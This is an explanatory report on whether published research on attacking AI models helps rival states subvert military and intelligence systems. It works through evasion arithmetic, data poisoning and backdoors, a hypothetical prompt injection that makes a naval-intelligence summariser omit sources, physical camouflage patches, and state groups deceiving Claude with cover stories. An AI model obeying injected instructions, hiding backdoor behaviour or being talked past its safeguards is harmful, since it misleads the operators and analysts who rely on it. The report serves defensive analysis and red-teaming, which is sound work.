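# Does published research on attacking and reading AI models help rival states subvert them?

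## What is counter-AI, and which published research could serve it?

Counter-AI is action by a state or other opponent to deceive, degrade, corrupt or take control of someone else's artificial intelligence (AI) system. Examples include a painted pattern that makes a drone's software label a tank as a lorry, and a tampered file in an intelligence model's training data. Armies have long used smokescreens against laser-guided munitions, thermal camouflage against infrared cameras and jammers against radar. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a study of the law of war, Kwik finds it unsurprising that equivalents should appear for AI.

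The meaning of "counter-AI" varies. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former leader of the CIA's digital transformation also uses the term for protecting one's own AI. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, train for "counter-AI warfare", which Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes as a plan to hit an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at once. Only the offensive sense matters for the dispute over publication.

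For more than a decade, researchers at universities and companies have published ways to fool AI models, get them to produce what their developers meant to block, corrupt the data they learn from, and read or alter their internal workings. Do those papers give rival militaries and intelligence services usable ways to subvert a country's AI systems, above all its defence systems, and does that danger outweigh what defenders learn from the same papers? A published flaw in ordinary software usually leads to a patch, but AI fits that pattern badly. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a study from the research institute RAND, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) sorted the weaknesses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) into 31 classes and concluded that many allow only a partial repair because they come from the way models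 learn. Attackers can use a published weakness of that kind for longer, and defenders can do less about it.

Much of counter-AI does not depend on published research about AI models. Defense One describes an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. This fooled the other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Its guns fired on false targets and revealed their own positions, and it lost more than half of its firing units. For *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, Kunertova (2026) asked experts what an adversary would most likely do to military AI. They named blinding the sensors on reconnaissance platforms, spreading misinformation to confuse the algorithms, cutting undersea cables and spying in suppliers'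 private laboratories. They also judged the human user more vulnerable than the data, the algorithms or the computing hardware. These are the opinions of interviewees and of one closed workshop, not the results of trials. They are still a useful caution against overstating the role of published machine-learning research, which bears mainly on the part of counter-AI that works through the model itself.

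### The systems a rival would aim at

A fielded system is an AI system that armed forces or intelligence services use, rather than a laboratory model. Three overlapping kinds matter most here.

Image recognition is the most familiar military use of AI. Kunertova reports that militaries already use computer vision to pick out vehicles, aircraft, ships and infrastructure in satellite, aircraft and drone images. Some drones carry such models on board and compare the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images to work out where they are when an enemy jams satellite navigation. Engineers train these models on thousands of drone videos of successful strikes. Anyone who paints, covers or rebuilds the object in front of the camera controls part of the model's input.

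Decision-support systems sort data and suggest options to commanders or analysts. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), an article on the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, it grew out of a project that began in 2017, and Palantir is its main software integrator. The system combines sensor and intelligence feeds in one interface, where users identify targets, weigh possible responses and track the outcome. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* notes that it relies partly on object detection in drone video and satellite imagery. An attack on image recognition can therefore also affect a commander who never looks at the image.

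The war with Iran was Maven's largest test so far. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* reports that defence officials say Maven helped identify and strike over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours and processes about six million pages of text a day. Neither figure shows how many of those targets analysts would have found without the software, or how many it got wrong.

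Reliance on Maven is still growing. Stanley told a conference in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Since 1 October the Marine Corps has opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level. NATO and Ukrainian forces also use the system, and Poland's defence ministry plans to buy it, according to Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir*. When a single platform replaces eight, a corrupted feed reaches more people, and fewer independent systems remain where someone might notice the discrepancy. Kunertova recommends for a related reason that NATO keep rehearsed secondary systems.

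General chatbots make up the remaining group. The Pentagon runs commercial ones on a portal called GenAI.mil, which it launched with Google's Gemini in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal had almost 1.7 million users in July, according to Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. On 31 August the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. People use them mostly for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration. ChatGPT users can upload files and build custom assistants for repeated tasks.

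The public literature may fit these chatbots better than it fits the other targets, though they look the least warlike. Anyone can experiment on the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, whereas nobody outside the government can experiment on Maven's detectors. Stanley describes what runs on the portal as "real, no-kidding frontier AI algorithms". But the government's versions may differ from the public ones in their training and filters, so a finding on one may not apply to the other.

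### Evasion, and why it is possible at all

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's reference on the field's vocabulary. It classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Access matters most here because it decides whether a rival state can carry out an attack that works in a university. The difficulty ratings in RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) also depend partly on access. A low-difficulty attack takes little skill and readily available tools, while a high-difficulty one takes advanced skills, specialised tools and deep access to the model, for instance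 to its weights. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers.

Four bodies of published research could serve counter-AI, and each requires the attacker to have access to something different, whether the input, the training data, the prompt or the weights. Evasion requires the least access. An evasion attack changes the input to a working model so that it gives the wrong answer, and the changed input is called an adversarial example. NIST gives the example of markings on a stop sign that make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign. A contributor to The Cipher Brief imagines a military version in which an adversary, without any hacking, puts a pattern on its vehicles that makes a reconnaissance drone classify them as civilian infrastructure.

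That last detail complicates one of Kunertova's main conclusions, that AI gives armies no vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks. Her conclusion is sound for stolen files and tampered databases, where the intruder must get past the same defences as any other hacker. But someone who paints a vehicle never enters a network, so good network security does not stop him. Alhajjar and colleagues, who examined generative AI component by component, judged that most of their 31 classes differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws.

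Why should a small change to a picture defeat a model that handles ordinary pictures well? The simplest answer comes from a linear classifier, a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that it takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, so 10,000 inputs, each a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, half of them each. The score is

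s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

and the classifier answers "tank" if s is above zero and "lorry" if it is below. An image of random pixels typically lands within about 3 of zero, so a photograph that scores 6 is a fairly confident "tank".

An attacker could now change every pixel by 0.01, which is between two and three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and too little for most people to see. If the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Across ten thousand pixels, the score falls by 10, from 6 to −4, and the classifier labels the photograph "lorry".

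A random change of the same size has much less effect. Each pixel still contributes 0.001, but the contributions raise or lower the score by chance and mostly cancel. The sum of 10,000 random steps is typically about the square root of that number, 100 steps, or 0.1 in all. The score moves from 6 to about 5.9 or 6.1, too little to change the result. The chosen change is a hundred times as strong as the random one, and this advantage grows with the number of inputs, because the chosen effect grows in proportion to that number and the random effect only in proportion to its square root. With 100 pixels, the advantage would be tenfold.

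A classifier can pass every test with grain, static and sensor noise and still fail against an opponent who chooses the noise.

The same arithmetic shows how much knowing the model helps an attacker. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and internals. One with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, so he cannot simply read off which pixels to darken. But he can prepare the attack on a surrogate, a model he holds that does a similar job. He may train the surrogate himself or download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can obtain. He may also build it from the target's own answers. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), a paper from a working group of US defence and intelligence bodies, already noted that attackers can approximately reconstruct a model for further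 analysis. Suppose the surrogate gives the right direction for 60 per cent of the weights and the wrong direction for the other 40.

| What the attacker knows | Fall in the score from a change of 0.01 per pixel | Change per pixel that brings a score of 6 down to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The sign of every weight | 10 | 0.006 |
| The signs, with 60 per cent of them right | 2 | 0.03 |
| Nothing (random noise) | about 0.1, up or down | about 0.6, if chance pushes the right way |

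An attacker using a surrogate model that is little better than a coin toss still gets twenty times the effect of noise, but needs a change five times as large as a fully informed attacker does. An attack prepared on one model tends to work on another, which is called transfer. Transfer is central for a rival state because it does not hold the models it wants to defeat. Shipp and colleagues singled it out as of special interest to government for that reason.

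The deep networks in actual use are more complicated than this textbook account. They stack many layers of such sums with a non-linear step after each, so the most damaging direction differs from one image to the next and the attacker has to compute it each time. Small changes can also build up from layer to layer. And a network may rely on patterns that do go with the label in its training images but that a person would never notice. An attacker can imitate these patterns, and they may partly explain why attacks transfer. The example also makes the attack easier than it would be in the field, because the attacker can set every pixel exactly, whereas someone who wants to deceive a drone has to work with paint, at a distance, in whatever light there is.

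An attacker can have several reasons for making a model give a wrong answer. Shipp and colleagues, writing about the defence of computer networks, distinguish attacks that pass off something malicious as harmless, attacks that cause so many false alarms that the system becomes useless, and attacks that provoke a specific reaction in whatever depends on the model. In targeting, these correspond to hiding a launcher, filling a field with false targets, and causing a strike on the wrong building.

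### Training data, prompts and weights

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or consults, so that its behaviour changes. The attacker acts earlier than in evasion and must reach the data, either inside the developer's systems or at the sources from which the developer collects it. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, gives the example of a hypothetical system that learns to recognise enemy armoured vehicles. Training it requires collecting many images of such vehicles. A rival who inserts mislabelled pictures, or who decides which of his vehicles get photographed, can influence what the system learns.

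The most worrying form is the backdoor, hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A detector with a backdoor could find tanks reliably in every acceptance test and miss only those that carry a certain mark. Poisoning can also be gradual. Shipp and colleagues describe "boiling frog" attacks on models that monitor a computer network for unusual activity and keep learning from live traffic. The attacker makes his traffic a little stranger each time, until the model has learned to treat it as normal.

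Alhajjar and colleagues found that training data carry the greatest overall risk of the components they examined, because a weakness that enters there persists and spreads to every place where the model is used. But data poisoning also faces practical hurdles. Kunertova points out that such attacks need prior intelligence about which datasets and processing centres to hit, and Shipp and colleagues cite evidence that simple changes in how the developer trains the model can make poisoned examples useless. An attacker who spends a year placing them may never learn whether they worked. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* treats poisoning as something the United States might do to its adversaries and must expect from them.

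Attacks through the prompt, the text that a language model receives and answers, came with chatbots. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a crime. Because the user writes it, a jailbreak is primarily a way to misuse a model, and only under certain conditions a way to subvert someone else's. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, web page or report, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. The attacker can do this without an account, as long as the model ends up reading the material.

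That condition is easy to meet on a portal whose users give files to a chatbot all day, though the attacker still has to get his document past whatever screens incoming mail and downloads. Alhajjar and colleagues count the points where outside text enters a generative system among the major exposures. They name the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and the retrieval systems that fetch documents for it. Retrieval also blurs the line between prompt injection and poisoning. Someone who plants a false report in a database that a model consults has poisoned its data, and if the report contains a hidden command, it is also prompt injection.

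Interpretability, the fourth body of work, explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. It was not originally developed with attackers in mind. The linear classifier needs no such explanation, because anyone who has its 10,000 weights can see which pixels count towards "tank". A modern language model has billions of weights and passes its input through many layers of unlabelled intermediate values. Interpretability researchers try to find which patterns of these values correspond to, for example, a topic or a refusal to answer.

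Once they have found such a pattern, they can often use it to change the model's behaviour. Activation steering does this by altering the model's internal values while it runs, for example by adding or subtracting the pattern for refusal as the model composes each word. It requires no change to the prompt and no retraining. But whoever does it must either run their own copy of the model or control the computer on which someone else runs it. That is full white-box access, which a rival doesn't normally have to another country's defence systems. A rival could steal the weights, which Kunertova lists among the aims of espionage against military AI, or study an open-weight model and hope that what it learns carries over.

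## Is a jailbreak the same as subverting a rival's AI system?

Writers on counter-AI often count jailbreaks as part of it. The former CIA official whose essay The Cipher Brief published, for instance, discusses examples of data poisoning and evasion, then warns that innocuous-looking prompts can make language models produce malware or instructions for crimes. The official names prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on such models, and later imagines an adversary who tampers with the AI behind intelligence analysis so that it overlooks important patterns.

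Jailbreaking a chatbot and subverting a rival's AI system harm different people. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write malware receives what he asked for and harms the people whose computers he attacks, whereas an intelligence model that overlooks a troop movement harms the people who asked it the question. There is plenty of evidence that criminals get chatbots to write malware, but it does not show that anyone has made an intelligence service's model overlook anything.

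### Who attacks, and who is harmed

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. An integrity violation makes the system produce output that suits the attacker instead of its user. An availability breakdown keeps people from getting timely answers. A privacy compromise extracts information the attacker should not have, such as the model's weights or the documents it is working on. They list misuse enablement separately and apply it only to generative AI. It means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. A tank detector isn't built to refuse requests, so nobody can jailbreak it, and jailbreak research has little bearing on the image recognition in drones.

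| Attack | Who attacks | Through what channel | Who is harmed | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | His own prompt | Usually third parties, such as the victims of a crime | Help that the developer meant to withhold (misuse) |
| Prompt injection | An outsider | A document, web page or message that the model reads | The user or operator | A false answer, no answer or a leak (integrity, availability, privacy) |
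| Evasion | An outsider | The object or signal that a sensor records | Whoever relies on the classification | A wrong label (integrity) |
| Data poisoning | Anyone who can reach the data | Training data, or a database that the model consults | Everyone who later relies on the model | Lasting errors or a backdoor (mainly integrity) |

A jailbreaker wants the model to work well, since wrong instructions for making a weapon are useless to him, while someone who injects prompts, poisons data or paints vehicles to mislead it wants the model to fail the people who rely on it.

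A jailbreak also normally stays inside one conversation. A language model's weights don't change while it answers, so a user who talks ChatGPT into writing malware has not altered what it tells an army logistics clerk. A user's prompt can reach beyond the conversation and subvert someone else's system when users share something behind the model, such as a database or a set of tools. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a user may write prompts to extract information that the operator gave the model in confidence. If the model runs as an agent, a program that acts through other software as well as writing text, the user may also get it to send harmful commands to the systems behind it.

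The Cipher Brief essay lists the dangers side by side, which is reasonable in a short appeal for attention and funding, since many of its readers will never have heard of adversarial machine learning. Both dangers also stem from the way models learn, and a government has to worry about both because malware from a jailbroken chatbot may end up in its own networks. But the list can mislead readers who draw policy from it. Withholding a paper on jailbreaks might make chatbots harder to misuse, but it would not protect a drone from being fooled by a painted pattern. Whether it would protect an intelligence system depends on how much of the technique carries over to that system.

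### What carries over to a closed system

An attacker has to be able to type into a model to jailbreak it. A rival can rarely do that on a closed military network, no matter how many jailbreaks they have read about.

Prompt injection requires only the power to alter something the model will read, which Vassilev and colleagues call resource control. It works because a language model receives its operator's instructions, its user's question and any retrieved documents through the same channel. Developers train models to give these different weight, but no hard barrier separates information from commands. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command.

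Jailbreak research becomes relevant to counter-AI when an attacker injects instructions, because these often conflict with what the operator told the model to do or what the developer trained it to refuse. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who put a jailbreak inside a document so that their own instructions replace the operator's, and say these attackers can use the same methods as in an ordinary jailbreak. A published jailbreak can therefore help a rival state, provided the state can get the jailbreak into something the target system reads.

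Suppose an intelligence unit monitors a foreign naval base through open sources. Every morning its software collects 200 web pages, including local news, shipping notices and forum posts, and a language model summarizes them in one page for an analyst. The foreign navy controls some of those websites and wants to hide the departure of several ships.

The navy could publish a false story that the ships are still in port, which is ordinary deception and needs no research on AI. But the story would be only one of the 200 pages being summarised, and if ten others mention the departure, a competent summary will report the disagreement. An injected instruction can change what the model does with the other 199 pages. Vassilev and colleagues cite demonstrations in which injected text made systems summarise sources wrongly, give answers that the attacker had chosen or leave certain sources out. The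 navy could use such an instruction to leave out the ten pages that mention the departure, which a false story alone could not do.

The navy could also try to make the software leak the unit's other documents. That requires a way to send data out, such as a web address that the software opens automatically, and a network that only imports pages doesn't provide one. A false summary works without one, but the navy gets nothing back and may never learn whether the analyst read it.

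How likely is such an attack to succeed? The following figures are illustrations, not measurements. Suppose that the software collects a given planted page half the time, and that it passes 40 per cent of the collected pages on to the model. A filter for suspicious text stops half of the planted pages that get this far. The model follows the injected instruction one time in ten, and the analyst misses half of the resulting errors. The chance that a single page succeeds is

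0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005

or one in 200. If the navy plants 100 pages and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, about 39 per cent. But the filter stops each page with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it would catch about ten of the hundred. Ten pages about one naval base, all with hidden commands to a summariser, would tell the unit that someone is attacking its software and roughly what he wants to hide.

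The navy would therefore do better to plant a few pages and raise the one-in-ten chance beforehand by practising on the same model. Such practice may be possible where armed forces use commercial models. Two sources told CBS News that US forces used Anthropic's Claude in the attack on Iran, and Claude is also on sale to the public. The Pentagon has not said exactly how it uses the model, so a rival who practised on the commercial version could not be sure the military set-up would react the same way.

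Good design can remove most of the attacker's advantage. Vassilev and colleagues judge that current defences do not stop every technique, and suggest that designers may have to assume injection will happen. Designers can divide the work among models with different permissions, or let models handle untrusted material only through narrow interfaces. In the naval example, one model could read each page separately and fill in a form with a place, a date and a type of event from a fixed list. Another model could then write the summary from the 200 forms without seeing the pages. A planted page could falsify only its own form, so the navy would gain no more than it could by publishing a false story. But the analyst would lose any information that doesn't fit on the form.

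Systems like the one in the example exist outside the American side too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group that ran thirteen AI agents on a schedule to collect public material, including pages on US military and government sites. Another part of the group's software summarised and scored the material in the style of intelligence reports. Whoever writes those American pages controls part of what the summariser reads, so the United States could also exploit the weakness.

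Jailbreaks can also serve counter-AI through insiders and captured devices, though these routes matter less. An insider can prompt the model, unlike an outsider, and the Pentagon's chatbot portal has so many users that a rival might well recruit one. But someone who can already copy files gains little from a jailbreak unless the model has access to more than he does. Vassilev and colleagues note that users can sometimes obtain database rows or document text that the system should only have summarised, in some cases just by asking. A captured drone or tablet that runs a language model lets the enemy question the model for as long as he likes, and perhaps gives him the weights as well. What he learns helps him against other devices only while they run the same model.

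Stolen credentials are even less help in subverting a rival's system. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen access keys. The keys gave him computing power at the owners' expense and hid his requests among theirs, but they did not let him change the answers the owners received.

### What states have done with commercial models

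Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers government-backed users of the Gemini chatbot in Iran, China, North Korea and Russia. They mostly used it for reconnaissance, research on software vulnerabilities and writing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025). Google described the jailbreak attempts it saw as "basic and based on publicly available prompts", which is direct evidence that hostile users, some of them backed by states, use published jailbreaks. The evidence that the jailbreaks helped them much is weaker, since Google saw no sign that these users were developing new capabilities, according to CPO Magazine's *Google's Gemini AI Abused by Multiple State-Sponsored Hackers for Cyber Attacks*.

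Google's researchers drew much the same line as NIST. According to Android Authority's summary, they separated attackers who use AI as a helper, for instance to write malware code, from attackers who try to make an AI system itself take unwanted actions, such as harvesting account data. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) had found attackers in live operations using a new kind of malware that draws on AI to change its behaviour while it runs. Some state-backed users had also learned to give Gemini a cover story, for example by posing as students in a hacking competition, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* (2025). In both cases, attackers are still using AI as a helper.

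The same month brought another case of deception. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by GTG-1002, a group the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to a law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, the group persuaded Claude that its members worked for a security company running defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

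The definition of counter-AI, read literally, covers this case, because a state-sponsored group deceived the AI system of an American company, Anthropic, which lost control of what its product was doing. In NIST's terms, though, it was misuse. The attack did not worsen the answers Claude gave to people who relied on it, and the organisations under attack would have been at risk from an unusually fast intruder whether or not they used any AI themselves.

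The Iran-linked case from September 2026 comes closest to involving the armed forces. An account used Claude to turn public information about US naval forces into what Anthropic called "targeting handbooks". According to The Siasat Daily's *Iran used Claude to track US warships, plan Khamenei's funeral*, the material included names from the captions of military photographs, transponder codes for ships and aircraft, and tools for querying commercial satellite images. The user also had Claude collect research on known flaws in shipboard equipment. OKDIARIO's *Lo que ha destapado Anthropic* reports seven flaws, in satellite terminals, communications equipment and an industrial control product. Anthropic did not say whether anyone used the results in a real operation. The Indian Express' *How Iran-linked users put Claude AI to work tracking US Navy warships* reports that Anthropic banned the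 account and passed what it knew to the US government.

None of these accounts of the naval case mentions a jailbreak. Iranian users got around Anthropic's block on their country with foreign phone numbers, servers abroad and VPNs, which hide a user's location. Much of what they asked for would have looked like ordinary programming or research. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards similarly let through many requests for surveillance software from two Iranian domestic surveillance units, although Claude refused to profile people directly. If states can get this much by splitting a task into smaller requests, keeping jailbreak papers secret would not have stopped them.

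None of these state operations turned a defender's own AI system against its users, but Google and Anthropic might not see such an attack because they monitor their own customers. A state could plant instructions in web pages for a Pentagon system to read without having an account with either company. The Pentagon would be the first to notice and would have little reason to publicize it. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable and novel, not typical. The reports are therefore good evidence about misuse but provide very little evidence about attacks on closed systems.

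Criminals already use prompt injection outside the laboratory. Anthropic tracks a Russian-speaking, financially motivated actor who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing environment and obtained the access keys stored there, including keys to several companies' models. He then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He was seeking an unreleased version of Claude but never reached it. Other criminals used prompt injection to steal keys from services built on LiteLLM, software that connects applications to many models. All these targets were commercial and open to the internet, and the thieves could see at once whether they had succeeded. A state attacking a military summariser would have neither that access nor that immediate feedback.

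The closest case to state counter-AI among Anthropic's cyber cases is a theft. A group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, and which used Claude throughout its operations, broke into companies that supply drones and their parts. It usually got in through phishing and stolen passwords. It stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Anthropic does not mention any later attempt to fool the drones, and the group may only have wanted to copy the product. But if the kit contains the vision model itself, anyone who has it can test a camouflage pattern on that model instead of a surrogate before painting a vehicle.

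## Can published attacks defeat AI systems that armed forces actually use?

Even with a stolen copy of a drone's vision model, someone who wants to hide a vehicle still has to print or paint camouflage and attach it to the vehicle. The camouflage then has to work from the drone's height, in that day's light and against any other sensors on board, and it has to fool anyone who looks at the pictures. Published attacks have rarely been tested under all of these conditions. *SABER*, a summary of the programme in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, attacks American battlefield AI to find its weaknesses, acknowledges that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings".

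### What the outdoor experiments measured

Researchers have tried attacks on real objects for almost a decade. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier misread the sign in 84.8 per cent of the frames. But they had the classifier's weights, and the camera was close to the sign. The classifier also only had to name the sign, whereas a reconnaissance drone must first find its objects in a wide landscape.

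Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested something closer to military use. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, to find cars in overhead images, then computed patterns designed to lower its confidence that a car was there. In simulation, they pasted the patterns into pictures of a street. Outdoors, they placed printed sheets on or around three cars and filmed them from the height of a ten-storey building, about 40 metres, and from a drone at about 60 metres.

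In the simulation, Woo and Lee scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises when a detector finds more of the cars and raises fewer false alarms. As a control, they also tried sheets with a random pattern.

| Where the sheets lay (simulation) | Score without sheets | Score with random sheets | Score with computed sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56 | 20 | 6 |
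| Around the car | 56 | 27 | 7 |
| On two sides of the car | 56 | 40 | 11 |

Woo and Lee conclude that the computed patterns cause most of the drop, and that merely covering something up doesn't. By this measure, their figures support that only for the sheets on two sides of the car. On the roof, a random sheet accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Their preferred measure, the average fall in the detector's confidence, shows a clearer advantage for the computed roof sheet (73 per cent against 29 for the random one). Still, a random roof sheet alone badly degraded the detector in this simulation, and anyone can use one without reading a paper on machine learning.

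Outdoors, the sheets cut the detector's average confidence by between 25 and 80 per cent. Roof sheets worked well from 40 metres, where they cut it by 66 to 80 per cent. From the drone at 60 metres, they cut it by 79 per cent in the shade, but by only 49 and 25 per cent in the sun. Sheets around the car had cut confidence most in simulation, by 86 per cent, but outdoors they cut it by 57 per cent in one test and 25 per cent in another.

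That hides a car only if it pushes the detector's confidence below the threshold for reporting one. Suppose the detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.9 and the operator has set the threshold at 0.5. Cutting confidence to a fifth of normal gives 0.18, so the car disappears from the screen, but cutting it to three-quarters gives 0.68, so the car stays. Woo and Lee don't report how often the detector missed the cars outdoors. Their outdoor results also don't include a random sheet, so it's unclear how much a plain tarpaulin would have achieved. The caption above those results cites another publication, so the measurements may not all be new.

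Neither experiment tested a product designed for use in the field. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tried attacks from the academic literature on the traffic-sign recognition in cars on sale to the public. One attack worked every time against a particular function of certain systems, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than the papers had led them to expect. One likely reason is that many of these systems remember a sign once they have detected it, so an attacker who hides the sign in nine frames out of ten gains nothing if the system detects it in the tenth.

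### What can go wrong on the way to the battlefield

A rival usually doesn't know the model it wants to attack and has only a surrogate. Woo and Lee gave their attacker the detector's weights to measure the upper bound of its vulnerability, and DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that most demonstrations have relied on the same access. In the linear example, the attacker made up for the surrogate's errors with a larger change to every pixel. An attacker using printed sheets can't do that, because ink has a limited range of colours. He would need a larger sheet, and Woo and Lee's already covered much of the roof. Woo and Lee also tested only one detector, so their results don't show that the same sheets would work on another.

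The attacker must also guess which camera will be used and where it will be. In an image where each pixel covers 15 centimetres of ground, a sheet the size of Woo and Lee's, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, fills roughly eight pixels by six. At 30 centimetres, which is good for a commercial satellite, it fills about four by three, and little of any pattern survives. The angle matters too, because a flat roof seen from 30 degrees above the horizon looks half as long, and a small attack drone that comes in low has almost no view of the roof.

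Bad weather weakens both the attack and the detector. When Woo and Lee simulated rain, snow, fog and changes of light, the roof sheet's effect on the detector's confidence fell from 73 to 64 per cent, but the detector's score on cars without a sheet also fell, from 56 to 34. Someone who can wait for bad weather may therefore not need the sheet to hide a car.

A drone also films many frames. Suppose a sheet hides the car from the detector in nine frames out of ten. At 25 frames a second, the chance of at least one detection in the first second would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, about 93 per cent, if the frames were independent. Consecutive frames look much alike, so the real chance is lower, but it rises as the drone moves and sees the car from new angles. Woo and Lee recommend that defenders compare detections across frames for this reason.

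How much several sensors help the defender depends on how the system combines them. Say a sheet defeats the optical camera 80 per cent of the time and the thermal camera 10 per cent of the time, independently. If the software reports a vehicle when either camera detects one, the sheet hides it in only 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent of cases. If the software requires both cameras to agree, which designers may prefer because it cuts false alarms, the sheet hides the vehicle in 82 per cent of cases. For a decoy that fools the cameras at the same rates, the percentages are reversed, and the system reports a false vehicle in 82 per cent of cases if one detection is enough and 8 per cent if both cameras must agree. Neither rule is safe against both tactics, which is a problem for a designer who doesn't know whether an opponent will hide real tanks or show false ones.

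Human approval has a similar gap, because it protects fairly well against false targets but hardly at all against hidden ones, unless analysts also check images in which the software found nothing. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes a drill during this year's African Lion exercise in Morocco in which a person approved the target before the artillery fired. That person could have caught a decoy, or a school that the software had labelled a barracks, but not a launcher that the software never displayed. There is also little time to examine a picture for signs of deception. The officer who described the drill said that the decision took three minutes, and that it might have taken two or three hours five years ago.

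On the other hand, a large printed sheet on a vehicle is conspicuous to anyone who looks, so the attack may draw an analyst's attention even as it hides the vehicle from the detector.

Finally, the defender may change the model. Kunertova writes that military image-recognition models match objects against libraries that their owners update regularly. A pattern that works in March may do little after an update in June, and the attacker gets no notice. If the defender captures or photographs a vehicle carrying the pattern, he can add it to the training images, and the pattern stops working on that model and perhaps on related ones. But he has to notice the pattern first, and he won't if the vehicle never appeared on a screen.

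### What SABER tests

DARPA designed its SABER program to test several of these obstacles together. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, was its first manager. In slides for prospective contractors, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), he faulted most academic work for ignoring both physically feasible attacks and the full system around the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he lists other things an opponent could attack, including the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

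A red team, which plays the enemy, first attacks a self-driving off-road vehicle and then a drone. Under the plan, the vehicle has optical, thermal, lidar and radar sensors and satellite navigation, while the drone has an optical camera and perhaps a thermal one. The red team tries to slow the vehicle down or make the drone's reconnaissance or strike mission fail. It may combine physical objects with hacking and jamming, as long as the attack makes the AI err.

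DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes test conditions that academic experiments usually lack. The organisers vary how much the red team knows about its target, from white-box through grey-box and black-box to a still more restricted "hidden-box" level. The team must deal with several sensors at once, and its success depends partly on the decisions of a person who supervises the machine. The organisers will also vary how stealthy the attacks are, since a crude attack that the defenders spot immediately may be worth little.

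Bastian's slides define a single score for the red team:

R = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the target's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and money the team spent preparing the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three θs are weights that add up to 1. A higher R means a more effective team. Each exercise has four experiments over nine months, and the goal for the last is an R 40 per cent above the baseline.

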